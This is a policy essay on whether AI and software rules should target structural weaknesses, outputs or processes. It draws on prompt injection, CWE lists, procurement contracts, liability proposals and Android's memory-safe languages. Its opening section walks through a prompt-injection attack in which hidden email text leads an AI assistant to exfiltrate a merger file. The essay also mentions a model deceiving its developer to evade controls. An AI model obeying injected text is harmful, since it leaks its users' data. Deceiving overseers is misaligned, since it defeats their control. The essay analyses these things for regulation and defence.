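# Should AI Rules Target Structural Weaknesses or Harmful Behaviour?

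## Where a rule can attach: weaknesses, vulnerabilities, outputs and incidents

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have to decide what their rules should apply to. A structural rule requires or forbids a feature of how developers build a system, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An example is a ban on letting text from strangers act as a command. An output rule forbids certain results or behaviour, such as leaking private data, and lets the developer decide how to prevent them. A reporting rule requires a company to tell an authority when a defined event occurs. All three can apply to a single accident, but they require very different things of the company and of the official who checks its compliance. Much of the vocabulary for comparing them comes from software security, where engineers have long faced a similar choice between repairing flaws one at a time and removing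 the conditions that produce them.

### From a hidden instruction to a leaked file

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read their email, search their files and send messages. Such a system is called an AI agent because it takes actions through tools instead of only answering questions. An outsider sends an employee an email containing hidden white-on-white text that tells the assistant to find the latest merger file and send it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text along with everything else, finds the file and sends it. This is a prompt injection attack, in which text that an AI system reads makes it follow someone other than its user or operator.

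Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had a flaw of this kind. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, according to the public record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after publication.

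Structural rules attach to the weakness that starts the chain ending in a leaked file. A weakness is a type of design or coding mistake that can lead to security flaws in many products. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the public catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), defines it more broadly as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The office assistant's weakness is that it lacks a trust boundary, the point in a system where software checks input from a less trusted source or keeps it from acting as a command. MITRE's *CWE-501* compares a trust boundary to a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data that the program treats as trustworthy on the other. In the assistant, the employee's request and the stranger's email reach the model as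 one run of text, and language models have no built-in way to tell an instruction from material to read. This is a new form of what CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, describes as the old problem of machines misreading data as code.

A vulnerability is one exploitable flaw in one product, usually an instance of a weakness. The Copilot flaw is a vulnerability, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public numbering scheme. One weakness can lead to many vulnerabilities. GCVE's page on prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists 19. Lawmakers can also write rules for vulnerabilities, such as a duty to patch known ones within a set time, but a patch repairs one product and leaves the weakness in all the others.

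The assistant then sends the file, and an output rule attaches to this bad action. An inspector can apply the rule without knowing how the email got the assistant to act. Harm is a separate step, because the same action may cause none. If the outside address is dead and the message bounces, the event is a near miss, meaning that it caused no reportable harm but foreseeably could have. If a rival reads the file, the company may lose the merger and sue the vendor under liability law.

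Last, a rule may require someone to report the event, and its wording determines whether a near miss counts. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 also covers one kind of event without such harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises a catastrophic risk. A leaked merger file would probably not be reportable under either law.

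### Why one leak has several root causes

A root cause is an underlying fault that lets later faults happen. MITRE's glossary equates it with the first critical error in a chain of weaknesses. In one of its examples, a program miscalculates how much memory it needs, reserves too little and then writes past the end of the reserved space. The miscalculation is the root cause. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* allows for more than one underlying cause, and the glossary uses "composite" for cases where two or more weaknesses must be present together. Removing any one of those weaknesses eliminates the risk or sharply reduces it.

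The office leak looks more like a composite than a chain. The assistant had to read text from strangers, have access to the merger file and be able to send mail to outsiders. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the leak, and there is nothing in the event itself that makes one of them *the* root cause.

Investigators could trace the leak to at least four causes. The system's structure put the email and the employee's request into one stream. Its configuration opened every shared folder to the assistant and let it send mail without asking anyone. Training had taught the model to follow instructions but included too few malicious ones for it to learn to ignore them. Managers had switched the assistant on for the whole company, perhaps despite a warning from their security staff.

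Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, a term they use for observable failures in handling input and not to imply a human-like mind. In their reading, the Copilot case involved all three. The software around the model did not filter the malicious input or stop the outgoing data. An attacker could place a request in an inbox that Copilot had access to. The model then either failed to distinguish the hidden command from the user's request or distinguished the two and followed the command anyway. Public information does not show which happened, and the remedies may well differ.

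The catalogue does not settle the matter either. Microsoft filed the flaw under a general entry for injection, although MITRE had published a specific entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, in November 2024. According to a note in that entry, the root cause "might be a different weakness" when the bad text comes from a third party, as in the office example.

This is a practical problem as well as one of classification. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, warns against investigations that stop at "the chatbot hallucinated". A hallucination can result from a poisoned training set, a hostile prompt or a flaw in the developer's standing instructions, and each needs a different remedy. The blueprint cites aviation as the model, because investigators there almost always also study the maintenance schedules, training and communication failures behind a technical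 fault.

Causes inside the software also differ in how hard they are to remove. A coding mistake is an error in carrying out a sound design. In an example from MITRE's glossary, a programmer wants a field to accept only digits, as for a telephone number, but writes a check that accepts any input containing a digit. Correcting one line fixes the mistake. An architectural weakness is in the design itself, so the product can mix trusted with untrusted data even when every line does what its author intended.

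Prompt injection can come about in either way. MITRE's entry gives the example of a chatbot that explains the difference between two items in the catalogue. An attacker enters an instruction to write a pirate poem where an item number belongs. A check that accepts only the letters CWE, a hyphen and some digits stops this attack, because legitimate item numbers have a fixed form. No such check can protect the office assistant, because emails can contain any text, so its makers would have to change what it can do once it has read a stranger's text.

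### Design, performance and management rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or output. Design rules, which the paper calls technology-based, intervene at the acting stage and prescribe the technology or the steps a company must use. Structural rules for AI belong in this group. Performance rules, like output rules for AI, specify outputs that must or must not occur. Management rules intervene at the planning stage and require the company to study its own hazards and write procedures to control them. Coglianese and Lazer had food and chemical plants in mind, but their test for choosing among these rules also applies to software, because it depends on what a government can find out and at what expense.

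A design rule for the office assistant might require a person to approve every file that leaves the company. The regulator has to know that approval works, and that it works for nearly all the products on sale. An inspector has to see the design or the code to enforce the rule, but need not wait for a leak. Coglianese and Lazer expect such rules to do well where firms have similar operations and the technology stays stable over time. The technology behind AI agents is fairly clearly not stable. A rule can partly avoid this problem by requiring a function, such as a trust boundary, and letting firms decide how to build it, but then the inspector has to judge whether the design provides that function, which is harder than checking for an approval button. MITRE rates automated scans of source code highly as a way to find some trust boundary violations in ordinary software, but its entry for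 prompt injection lists only attack tests and design reviews.

A performance rule would forbid the assistant from sending confidential files to unauthorised recipients. To enforce it, the regulator would need workable definitions of "confidential" and "unauthorised" and a way to detect leaks, but not a theory of prompt injection. Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance rules are generally more cost-effective than design rules when a government can monitor the output, but that this advantage shrinks when monitoring is difficult or very expensive. Leaks are hard to detect because thieves don't report them, and operators also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

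A regulator can instead test products before sale, but a test measures resistance only to the attacks the testers thought of. The same input also does not always produce the same output, so MITRE advises developers to run each test several times and to test again whenever the model changes.

American meat inspectors faced a similar difficulty. They relied on the look and smell of carcasses, and could learn little about microbes that way. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that required meat and poultry firms to analyse the hazards at each stage of processing, choose the points where they could control them, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records. A management rule for AI might require the company to list every place where outside text reaches its assistant, decide which actions need approval, test the safeguards and keep the results.

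Under a management rule, the regulator needs only a general grasp of the goal, but must judge whether a company's plan is serious and whether the company follows it. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for such rules where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ widely or change fast. That description fits AI agents fairly well. They call the benefits only potential, because a firm may plan and then not act. One of their cases, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, requires firms to write plans for using less of the chemicals but not to carry them out.

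Liability applies after harm has occurred, and courts make most of the decisions. A court needs a claimant who knows of the loss, proof linking it to the defendant and, in many cases, evidence of how careful the defendant was. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone sometimes gives firms too little reason to take care, especially with problems such as pollution. Leaks may be another such problem, because a company that loses a deal may never learn that a file was leaked.

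Reporting rules need the least engineering knowledge at the start, since the authority has only to define the event. After that it depends on the company to notice the event and to have kept the evidence. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would want:

- logs of everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it;
- documentation of the system and of recent changes to it;
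- details of the tools it could use and what it did with them.

In 2025, they report, the AI developer Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If a leak is discovered in the sixth week after it happens, an investigator could have no logs. Reports can also be meant to make managers notice their own accidents, and Coglianese and Lazer class a disclosure rule with that aim as a basic form of management rule.

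### The case for each side

In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. Schneier (2024) writes in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that AT&T could change its signalling tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but could not fix the general class of exploit because data and control used the same channel. Enforcing a rule against unpaid calls would have meant catching people one by one, whereas requiring a separate channel for commands would have stopped the whistle and every later trick of that kind without anyone having to anticipate them. This is the argument for structural rules, and it also applies to the office assistant. If outside text cannot make the assistant send a file, it doesn't matter how an attacker words or hides the text, and the protection is in place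 before any file goes missing.

The argument depends on the regulator picking a structure that works. If it picks a poor one, every firm still has to adopt it. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that mandating a technology can remove firms' incentive to look for something cheaper.

Defenders of output rules can reply that a missing trust boundary harms no one by itself, and that people care whether the merger file got out. A rule against the leak also covers leaks with other causes, such as a wrong folder permission or a plain bug, and it stays valid when the technology changes. Engineers can comply by withholding the sending tool, filtering outgoing mail, asking for approval or using a method that nobody has invented yet, and the rule does not penalise a crude design that never leaks. This reasoning holds only if someone reliably sees the bad output and society can tolerate a first occurrence.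 A leaked merger file only costs money, but several of the events in SB 53's definition involve deaths.

Both kinds of rule also change what companies do, in ways that lawmakers may not expect. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that when regulators target particular applications or technical features, risk tends to move to where fewer people are watching, and firms may split up or rebrand systems to stay outside a category. The argument is theoretical, but similar problems could arise with the office assistant. If a rule covered assistants that send mail, a vendor could sell the sending feature as a separate product, and a company penalised for every leak it detects would have a reason to detect fewer.

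## Government contracts that name software weaknesses

A government can impose a structural rule on the software it buys without passing a law, by writing the rule into the contract. American officials have tried this several times since 2009 with MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, usually through a list of the 25 most dangerous. These efforts have tested rules that name weaknesses directly, although nobody seems to have kept good records of the results.

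### How MITRE chooses the 25

The CWE catalogue grew out of work by researchers who grouped more than 1,500 recorded vulnerabilities into roughly 290 types, as MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* recounts, and the first public draft followed in March 2006. The version released in October 2026 has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

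MITRE arranges software weaknesses on four levels called Pillar, Class, Base and Variant, from the most abstract to the most specific. For example, a program might copy more text into a block of memory than the block can hold. If the block is on the stack, where a program keeps the working data of its current task, the mistake is a "stack-based buffer overflow", which is a Variant. Above it is the Base entry "out-of-bounds write", which covers any writing outside the intended memory, and above that is a Class for every failure to stay within a memory buffer.

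How abstract an entry is matters a good deal in a contract. A vendor's programmers can search their code for stack-based overflows, but "improper access control", a Pillar that ranks 19th on the latest list, covers so many mistakes that a promise to avoid it means very little. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* lists 3 of the 25 entries as "discouraged" for classifying vulnerabilities, a label that depends partly on how abstract an entry is.

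The newest list, for 2025, came out in December of that year. MITRE's staff began with 39,080 vulnerabilities published in the twelve months to 1 June 2025, as MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* explains, and counted how many each weakness had caused. They also averaged the severity of those vulnerabilities on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. They then rescaled both figures, so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and multiplied them:

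- frequency = (count − lowest count) ÷ (highest count − lowest count)
- severity = (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) ÷ (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)
- score = frequency × severity × 100

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most common weakness accounts for 5,001 vulnerabilities and the rarest for 1, and that severity runs from 2 to 10. A weakness with 2,001 vulnerabilities and an average severity of 6 has a frequency of 2,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4, and a severity of 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. It scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. A second weakness has a much higher average severity, 9.2, but accounts for only 501 vulnerabilities. It scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9, so it ranks lower.

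Because MITRE multiplies the two parts, a weakness with few records scores close to zero however bad its consequences. MITRE intends this, because it does not think the list should include mistakes developers are not making. The method works less well for new technology. Cross-site scripting, in which a web page passes a stranger's text to a visitor's browser and the browser runs it as code, is first on the list and gained more than 3,000 records in a single year. By comparison, the 19 vulnerabilities that GCVE lists under prompt injection would give it a frequency below 0.01 and a score below 1, and it is not among the 25. Number 20, "exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorized actor", would fit the leaked merger file, but it describes the result of a mistake more than the mistake itself, so even a list of weaknesses can contain something close to an output rule.

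The ranking also depends on how MITRE counts. In earlier years its staff merged specific entries into a simplified set of 130 before counting. In 2025 they stopped, and four entries that the old method had kept out joined the list. The entry for improper privilege management dropped off. It had 219 records of its own and would have had 633 with those of its more specific entries included, which MITRE thinks would probably have kept it on. If a contract required a vendor to deal with "the current list", the vendor's duties would have changed that winter even though its software and the attacks on it had not.

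Some entries hardly move at all. SwA Forum's *Key Practices for Mitigating the Most Egregious Exploitable Software Weaknesses* (2009) reprints the first list, for which about 40 experts had to estimate how common each weakness was because statistics were not readily available. Six of its entries are also on the 2025 list:

- cross-site scripting;
- SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command;
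- operating-system command injection;
- code injection;
- cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in;
- improper input validation.

The first four are failures to stop data from acting as a command. Others remain under narrower names. For example, the 2025 list replaces the general memory-buffer entry of 2009 with several specific ones.

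These old weaknesses still do damage. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries trace back to types of weakness that have been on the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA's staff attribute the survival of these weaknesses to organisational culture and slow adoption of better practice, not to an unsolved technical problem. The figure supports rules aimed at whole types of flaw. It also suggests that publishing a list will not be enough, because developers have had the names of these mistakes for many years.

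A buyer who mainly wants to stop attacks might choose different weaknesses from those in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. Operating-system command injection ranks ninth on that list but accounts for 20 vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, more than any other entry. Seven entries account for none, including cross-site request forgery, which ranks third. MITRE's *2025 KEV Insights* explains that the Top 25 counts what developers and researchers report, whereas the catalogue records what attackers use. The comparison rests on only 182 exploited vulnerabilities, so small differences between entries mean little.

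### New York's draft clause

In January 2009, a day after the first list came out, *InternetNews* reported that New York State planned to put it into contracts. According to *New York Plans Application Security Program*, Will Pelgrin, the head of the state's cyber security office, had written the contract language with Jim Routh, the security chief of a large financial clearing company. Vendors would have to analyse the 25 errors and document that they had mitigated them. Pelgrin was still sending the text to the state's information security officers for review.

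Such contracts appealed to buyers partly for financial reasons. The Software Assurance (SwA) Forum, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, estimated in *Software Assurance in Acquisition and Contract Language* (2009) that continually patching a weak component could cost up to three times the original price of secure software. The buyer usually pays for this patching if the contract doesn't cover it.

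The draft applied to software written for one customer, not to off-the-shelf products. According to Orange Business' *An end to common security programming errors*, vendors had to test for the 25 errors, have other programmers review the code, and document how they controlled changes, built the software and used other companies' components. The central clause, quoted in Dark Reading's *Proposal Would Hold Software Developers Accountable For Security Bugs*, required the vendor to "conduct a threat assessment and analysis of vulnerability information", including the current list, and to report any vulnerability, threat or risk to the purchaser in writing as soon as possible.

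The quoted clause required less than the publicity implied. Alan Paller, director of research at the SANS Institute, the training organisation that produced the list with MITRE, said the language would bind vendors to deliver applications free of the 25 errors. But a vendor could satisfy the clause by looking for the errors and reporting what it found. Paller also said the final wording should ideally add a warranty that the vendor would correct the errors at its own expense, which suggests that the draft contained no such warranty. Vendors had to certify that they had mitigated the errors, but a mitigated weakness may still be in the code, protected by some other defence. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the draft was mostly a management rule that used a list of weaknesses to set what vendors had to address.

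The official who applies such a clause has little work to do, because the vendor does the analysis. But an official without engineering help would have trouble telling a careful report from a careless one.

It is unclear how far New York took the requirement. Route Fifty's *New York adds security requirement to software contracts* (2009) described a plan to put it in all software contracts. A year later, Route Fifty's *Security agencies release Top 25 programming errors* (2010) still called the standards a draft and said a working group was developing the language. By then SANS, MITRE and several federal agencies were promoting similar wording to other buyers, though an official at the Department of Homeland Security told Dark Reading that any use of it would be voluntary.

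The wording spread. Paller said in Nextgov's *Groups release top 25 programming errors to improve cybersecurity* (2009) that several states were adding the list to their procurement language. A state contract reproduced in Law Insider's *Application Programming and Development Standards Sample Clauses* requires the contractor to develop applications from guidelines "such as" the Top 25, scan the code and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to act on the results. Malaysia's government guidelines for buying information technology, *Garis Panduan Perolehan Teknologi Maklumat & Komunikasi (ICT) Kerajaan*, contain a clause so close to New York's that one very likely derives from the other, or both from the same template. Wall (2011) quotes a mailing-list exchange from that year in which James Manico said that New York's purchasers and others had for years based contracts on similar material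 from OWASP, a web-security group.

This is evidence that officials copied a text, but it doesn't show how many contracts contained the clause or how many vendors failed a check. No comparison of flaws in software bought with and without the clause appears to exist. MITRE also now calculates the list from publicly numbered vulnerabilities, which mostly concern products with many users. Software written for one state agency seldom gets such numbers, so the list may not reflect the mistakes in that software, which would limit what the clause could achieve.

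### Absence as a condition of delivery

New York would have asked vendors for analysis, whereas a Defense Department working group proposed eight years later that contractors deliver software free of listed weaknesses. Under the sample wording in its working paper, *Incorporating Software Assurance into Department of Defense Acquisition Contracts* (Department of Defense, 2017), the government gives the main contractor a list of the "Top-n most important CWEs". The contractor's duty to exclude all of them covers subcontractors' work and reused code, including open-source code. The penalty for a listed weakness is mild, since the contractor "shall be liable only to repair the defect", at its own expense and within a number of days set in the contract.

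The office running each programme chooses its own list. Its staff rank the weaknesses by the danger to their mission and sort them into those that must not be in the released software, those that should be removed, those that can be removed, and the rest, which the government accepts as risks. They can revise the ranking during development, for instance when someone discovers a new weakness that affects the system. The office for a public website and the office for a missile's guidance software could therefore ban different weaknesses. This avoids the problem with a national ranking, which reflects what people happen to report, but it requires an office that understands both the software and its likely attackers.

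Next the office has to decide how to look for the weaknesses. No tool searches for everything in the catalogue, so the paper relies on coverage claims, in which a tool's maker states which CWE entries the tool tries to detect. An official can compare the claims for several tools with the office's own list, see which banned weaknesses no tool covers, and assign those to another method, such as a design review or a simulated attack. The sample objectives call for at least two commercial tools that analyse code without running it, because each detects problems differently. A coverage claim helps find gaps but gives no success rate, so a tool that looks for SQL injection may still miss half the cases.

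The check comes at a milestone before final testing. The contractor submits a report that lists the weaknesses still in the software and gives a decision on each one. The government then checks that the banned weaknesses are absent. If any remain, the milestone stays open until the contractor repairs them. This process requires the government to have the source code and every library, and the paper calls a clause on their delivery crucial.

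A contract can supplement the ban with a financial incentive. One sample ties part of the contractor's award fee to eliminating the 25 worst weaknesses. Eliminating the first five earns none of that part, the first ten earns 20%, the first fifteen 40%, the first twenty 60%, and all 25 the whole amount. This gives a contractor a good reason to finish the list, but the largest increase, 40 percentage points, is for the last five weaknesses, which the government considers the least dangerous on the list.

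The working group described all this as material for programmes to adapt, and said that a successor document would report which approaches had worked and which to avoid. The 2017 paper has no figures on whether contractors delivered code with fewer weaknesses. On existing projects, the contractor has to agree to any change, and the new checks can be costly and disruptive.

### From the product to the vendor's process

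A company that sells one product to thousands of customers is unlikely to give each of them its source code, so purchasers of commercial software have to ask for something else. CISA's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024) advises procurement managers to use the list as a benchmark when they evaluate vendors, but does not make it a condition of sale. Among other questions, CISA's *Software Acquisition Guide* asks suppliers whether they use industry standards to find and manage vulnerabilities, and report unpatched ones in a machine-readable format. It also asks whether they have used secure-by-design methods, which aim to remove whole classes of flaw before sale, and have built and tested the product under recognised frameworks. A supplier could truthfully answer yes to both questions and still sell a product with an SQL injection flaw.

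The federal government's broadest requirement also concerned process. After a May 2021 executive order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies in September 2022 to obtain signed statements from software producers. The White House approved a common form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. Some agencies had started earlier. NASA (2023) sent producers a checklist drawn from the Secure Software Development Framework of the standards agency NIST and asked for a statement of conformity on company letterhead, but allowed an outside assessment instead.

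Producers who signed attested that they followed certain development practices, not that their product was free of the weaknesses in the catalogue. This made the statement much easier to sign honestly, and a flaw discovered later did not show it to be false.

On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the attestation requirement. Its director's memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), called the earlier policy "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that fit their own risks. They may still use the form and may require vendors to supply a list of a product's components on request, but neither is mandatory. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) adds that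 the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the federal procurement rules. A vendor may now face different demands from each agency, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) also predicts.

Steve Lipner, the director of the industry body SAFECode, did not think the attestation requirement was burdensome. He argues in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's framework anyway, and his main complaint was that the form covered only some of the framework's practices. SAFECode's members are probably the companies best able to comply, so smaller vendors may have found it harder. "Unproven" is the fairer charge, since a signed form shows little about the code. But Vought offers no evidence that requirements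 tailored by each agency work better.

### From contract clauses to liability

A contract that names software weaknesses protects the buyer who signs it. A hospital that buys the same product without such a clause, or a patient whose records leak from it, benefits only if the vendor fixes the product for everyone. Some legal scholars would therefore put lists of known flaws into liability law, so that people harmed by insecure software could recover their losses.

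Jim Dempsey, an American specialist in cybersecurity law, proposed a scheme of this kind in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), a paper for the legal site Lawfare. It would set a minimum standard of care by listing specific product features and behaviours, drawn from well-known coding weaknesses, that vendors must avoid. Dempsey doesn't think a list can cover everything, so courts would judge other flaws by the ordinary law on defective products. A vendor that had followed sound development practices would have a safe harbour, or protection from liability, for any of these other flaws that were hard to detect.

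The scheme's floor and safe harbour require different evidence. To apply the floor, a court needs to know what is in the product and whether it caused the loss. Neither good intentions nor a well-run development process excuses a flaw that every competent developer knows how to avoid. To apply the safe harbour, the court has to examine the development process, much as under the federal attestation.

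Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky start from vendors' conduct in *Shields Up for Software* (2023), also for Lawfare. They propose a safe harbour for vendors that follow listed best practices, and an "inverse" safe harbour that makes vendors automatically liable if they engage in listed worst practices. A password written permanently into the code, which was on the 2009 list, would be a natural candidate for the worst-practice list. That list could be short, since it is meant to catch behaviour that nobody would defend. Courts would decide everything between the two lists.

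The earlier contracts imposed milder penalties than these schemes. A vendor that breached New York's draft contract had to provide a report, and a Defense Department contractor has to make repairs. Damages would give vendors much more reason to act, and to dispute what the list of weaknesses means.

Gary McGraw, whose security company had worked on the Top 25, was an early critic of the idea. He told Dark Reading in 2010 that contractual liability would produce "zero lawsuits" and more expensive software, and that the market was already making marked progress. No prominent case seems to have come from the contracts so far, which fits his prediction. His confidence in the market looks less justified now that old, familiar weaknesses account for two-fifths of CISA's exploited vulnerabilities. Paller replied at the time that a clear list also helps developers, because they know what they have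 to do to avoid legal trouble.

### What a vendor can honestly promise

Tools miss weaknesses, so vendors may have to pay for flaws they had no practical way to find. Chris Wysopal, whose company Veracode tests software, said in 2010 that he couldn't see a developer being held accountable for a defect if the software had passed a test that missed it. The Defense Department's paper treats automated tools as necessary, because searching by hand is slow and error-prone, but insists on combining them with other methods. It excludes undetectable vulnerabilities on the ground that an adversary could not use them either. But an attacker with a better tool or more patience may find vulnerabilities that the contractor could not.

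The objection is weaker against liability than against a check at delivery. An inspector has to search the whole program for flaws that may not be there, while a court usually deals with one flaw that an attack has already exposed. Dempsey's safe harbour would also protect a careful vendor from claims over obscure flaws. The floor should still cover only mistakes that a developer can avoid by following a known method, so that liability does not depend on whether a scanner happens to find a flaw.

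Classification is a harder problem. MITRE's staff flagged 9,468 of the records behind the 2025 list, nearly a quarter, because their weakness labels might be wrong or too vague. They received corrections or confirmations for only 2,459. Organisations close to the products, often the vendors, supply many of these labels. Today a vendor loses nothing by choosing a precise label. If vendors owed damages only when the label was precise, some would choose vague ones, and MITRE's data would get worse. A court or an independent analyst would have to decide which weakness a flaw belongs to.

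A list may also encourage vendors to address only the weaknesses on it. The SwA Forum, which reprinted the 2009 list in its guide, warned of "negative validation", in which someone checks a product against known bad things and assumes it is safe if none appear. The Defense Department's scheme comes close to writing that assumption into the contract, since it treats every weakness outside the ranked groups as an acceptable risk. Its sample for grading bids gives 10 points out of 100 for naming a report correctly and another 10 for formatting it. Finding six to ten different weaknesses also earns 20 points.

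Supporters can reply that minimal compliance would still be an improvement. The stubborn weaknesses are behind 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue, so the gain from eliminating only those would probably be large, even though the figure measures vulnerabilities rather than attacks and attackers would presumably turn to other flaws in time. Dempsey's second layer addresses the objection more directly, because a vendor that satisfies the list can still be liable for other defects.

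The last difficulty is that tests can prove a weakness is present but not that it is absent. A test that finds no SQL injection shows only that the inputs tried did not trigger it. The Defense Department's working group wrote that "we assert" software is free of vulnerabilities after validating that the most dangerous ones are absent, and "assert" is accurate because a certificate based on tests is an informed opinion. If the law treats that certificate as a guarantee, only careless vendors will sign it.

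A vendor can instead promise that it built the product in a particular way. A well-known method for preventing SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database its command first and the user's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as part of the command. A vendor can promise that every query in the product works this way, and an inspector with the source code can check each query without having to imagine every hostile input. This promise is narrower than a certificate of absence and much easier to verify. The contract then has to specify a construction that excludes the weakness instead of naming the weakness itself, which is possible only where engineers have found such a construction.

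## Memory-safe languages: what removing a class of flaws achieved

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection wherever programmers use them, and a memory-safe programming language prevents a larger group of flaws in nearly all the code written in it. Google has published several years of figures on the effects of moving new development of Android, its phone operating system, to such languages. These figures are probably the best available evidence that changing how people build software can remove a weakness on a large scale, although no government required Google to make the change.

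### How a language rules out a flaw

A memory-safety flaw is one in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't be using at that moment. For example, a program might reserve 16 bytes for a username and receive 40 from an attacker. In C and C++, the languages used for much of the older system software, nothing has to stop the program from copying all 40, and the extra 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that includes the address of the code the program will run next, the attacker may be able to take control. In another common case, a program keeps using a block of memory after giving it back, when the block may contain something the attacker put there.

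Memory-safe languages leave much less of this to the programmer. Java and Kotlin manage memory automatically. Rust offers about as much control as C++, but its compiler rejects code that might use a block of memory after giving it back, and the finished program checks lengths as it runs. The 40-byte username then stops the program with an error, which can still be a serious problem but doesn't give the attacker control.

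Memory-safety flaws can still occur in Rust. Some code has to deal directly with hardware or with components in other languages, and Rust lets programmers mark such passages "unsafe" and take responsibility for their safety. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that these passages make up about 4% of Android's Rust code and considers a simple ban on them unworkable.

The older remedies for memory-safety flaws don't stop programmers from repeating the same mistakes. Google (2024) lists three such remedies: patching flaws after someone reports them, adding defences that make flaws harder to exploit, and searching for flaws before attackers find them. The search often relies on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. Researchers have still found vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code.

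### What happened in Android

Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, when the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. The share stayed above 70% for the next two years, according to a chart in Vander Stoep's post. By 2022 it had fallen to 35%, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13*, and for the first time these flaws were not the majority. The share kept falling in 2023, reached 24% in 2024 and dropped below 20% in 2025.

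The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, so the drop in their share can't be explained only by researchers reporting more flaws of other kinds. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. The one exception it mentions is a slight rise in 2023, a year with unusually many reports.

Google did not rewrite its old code, and most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The share fell anyway because flaws have a limited life. People find and fix them, so code that has been in use for years contains fewer than code from last month. If λ is the average lifetime of a flaw in years, the fraction that remains after t years is

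e^(−t/λ)

Google's simulation uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. The fraction of flaws remaining after five years is e^(−2), or about 0.135, so new code has roughly 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) measured longer lifetimes in open-source software, which reduce the ratio to 3.4.

An example with invented numbers shows why new code matters so much. A system contains 1,000 memory-safety flaws, and its programmers add 400 a year. Flaws last 2.5 years on average, so about 400 also disappear each year and the total stays at 1,000 despite continual patching. If the programmers then write most new code in a safe language and add only 100 flaws a year, the total falls to about 350 in five years and levels off at 250, even though nobody rewrites the existing code.

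Vander Stoep's comparison of the languages themselves favours Rust even more. Android contained roughly 5 million lines of Rust in 2025, and its developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability there, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in an image library. The team fixed it before any public release, and Android's standard memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit. The allocator puts inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silent damage.

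A density based on a single flaw is unreliable, and researchers have had far longer to search the C and C++ code. But the gap is so wide that even if Google had missed 99 of every 100 flaws in its Rust code, that code's density would still be 50 times lower than that of the C and C++ code.

It is harder to say how much of Android's overall improvement came from the languages, because there is no comparable version of Android that stayed with C++. Google was also making its old code safer over the same period, and it suggests that this work may be why the results were better than in its simulation. The timing and the difference between the languages give strong reason to think the policy helped, but the figures don't isolate its effect.

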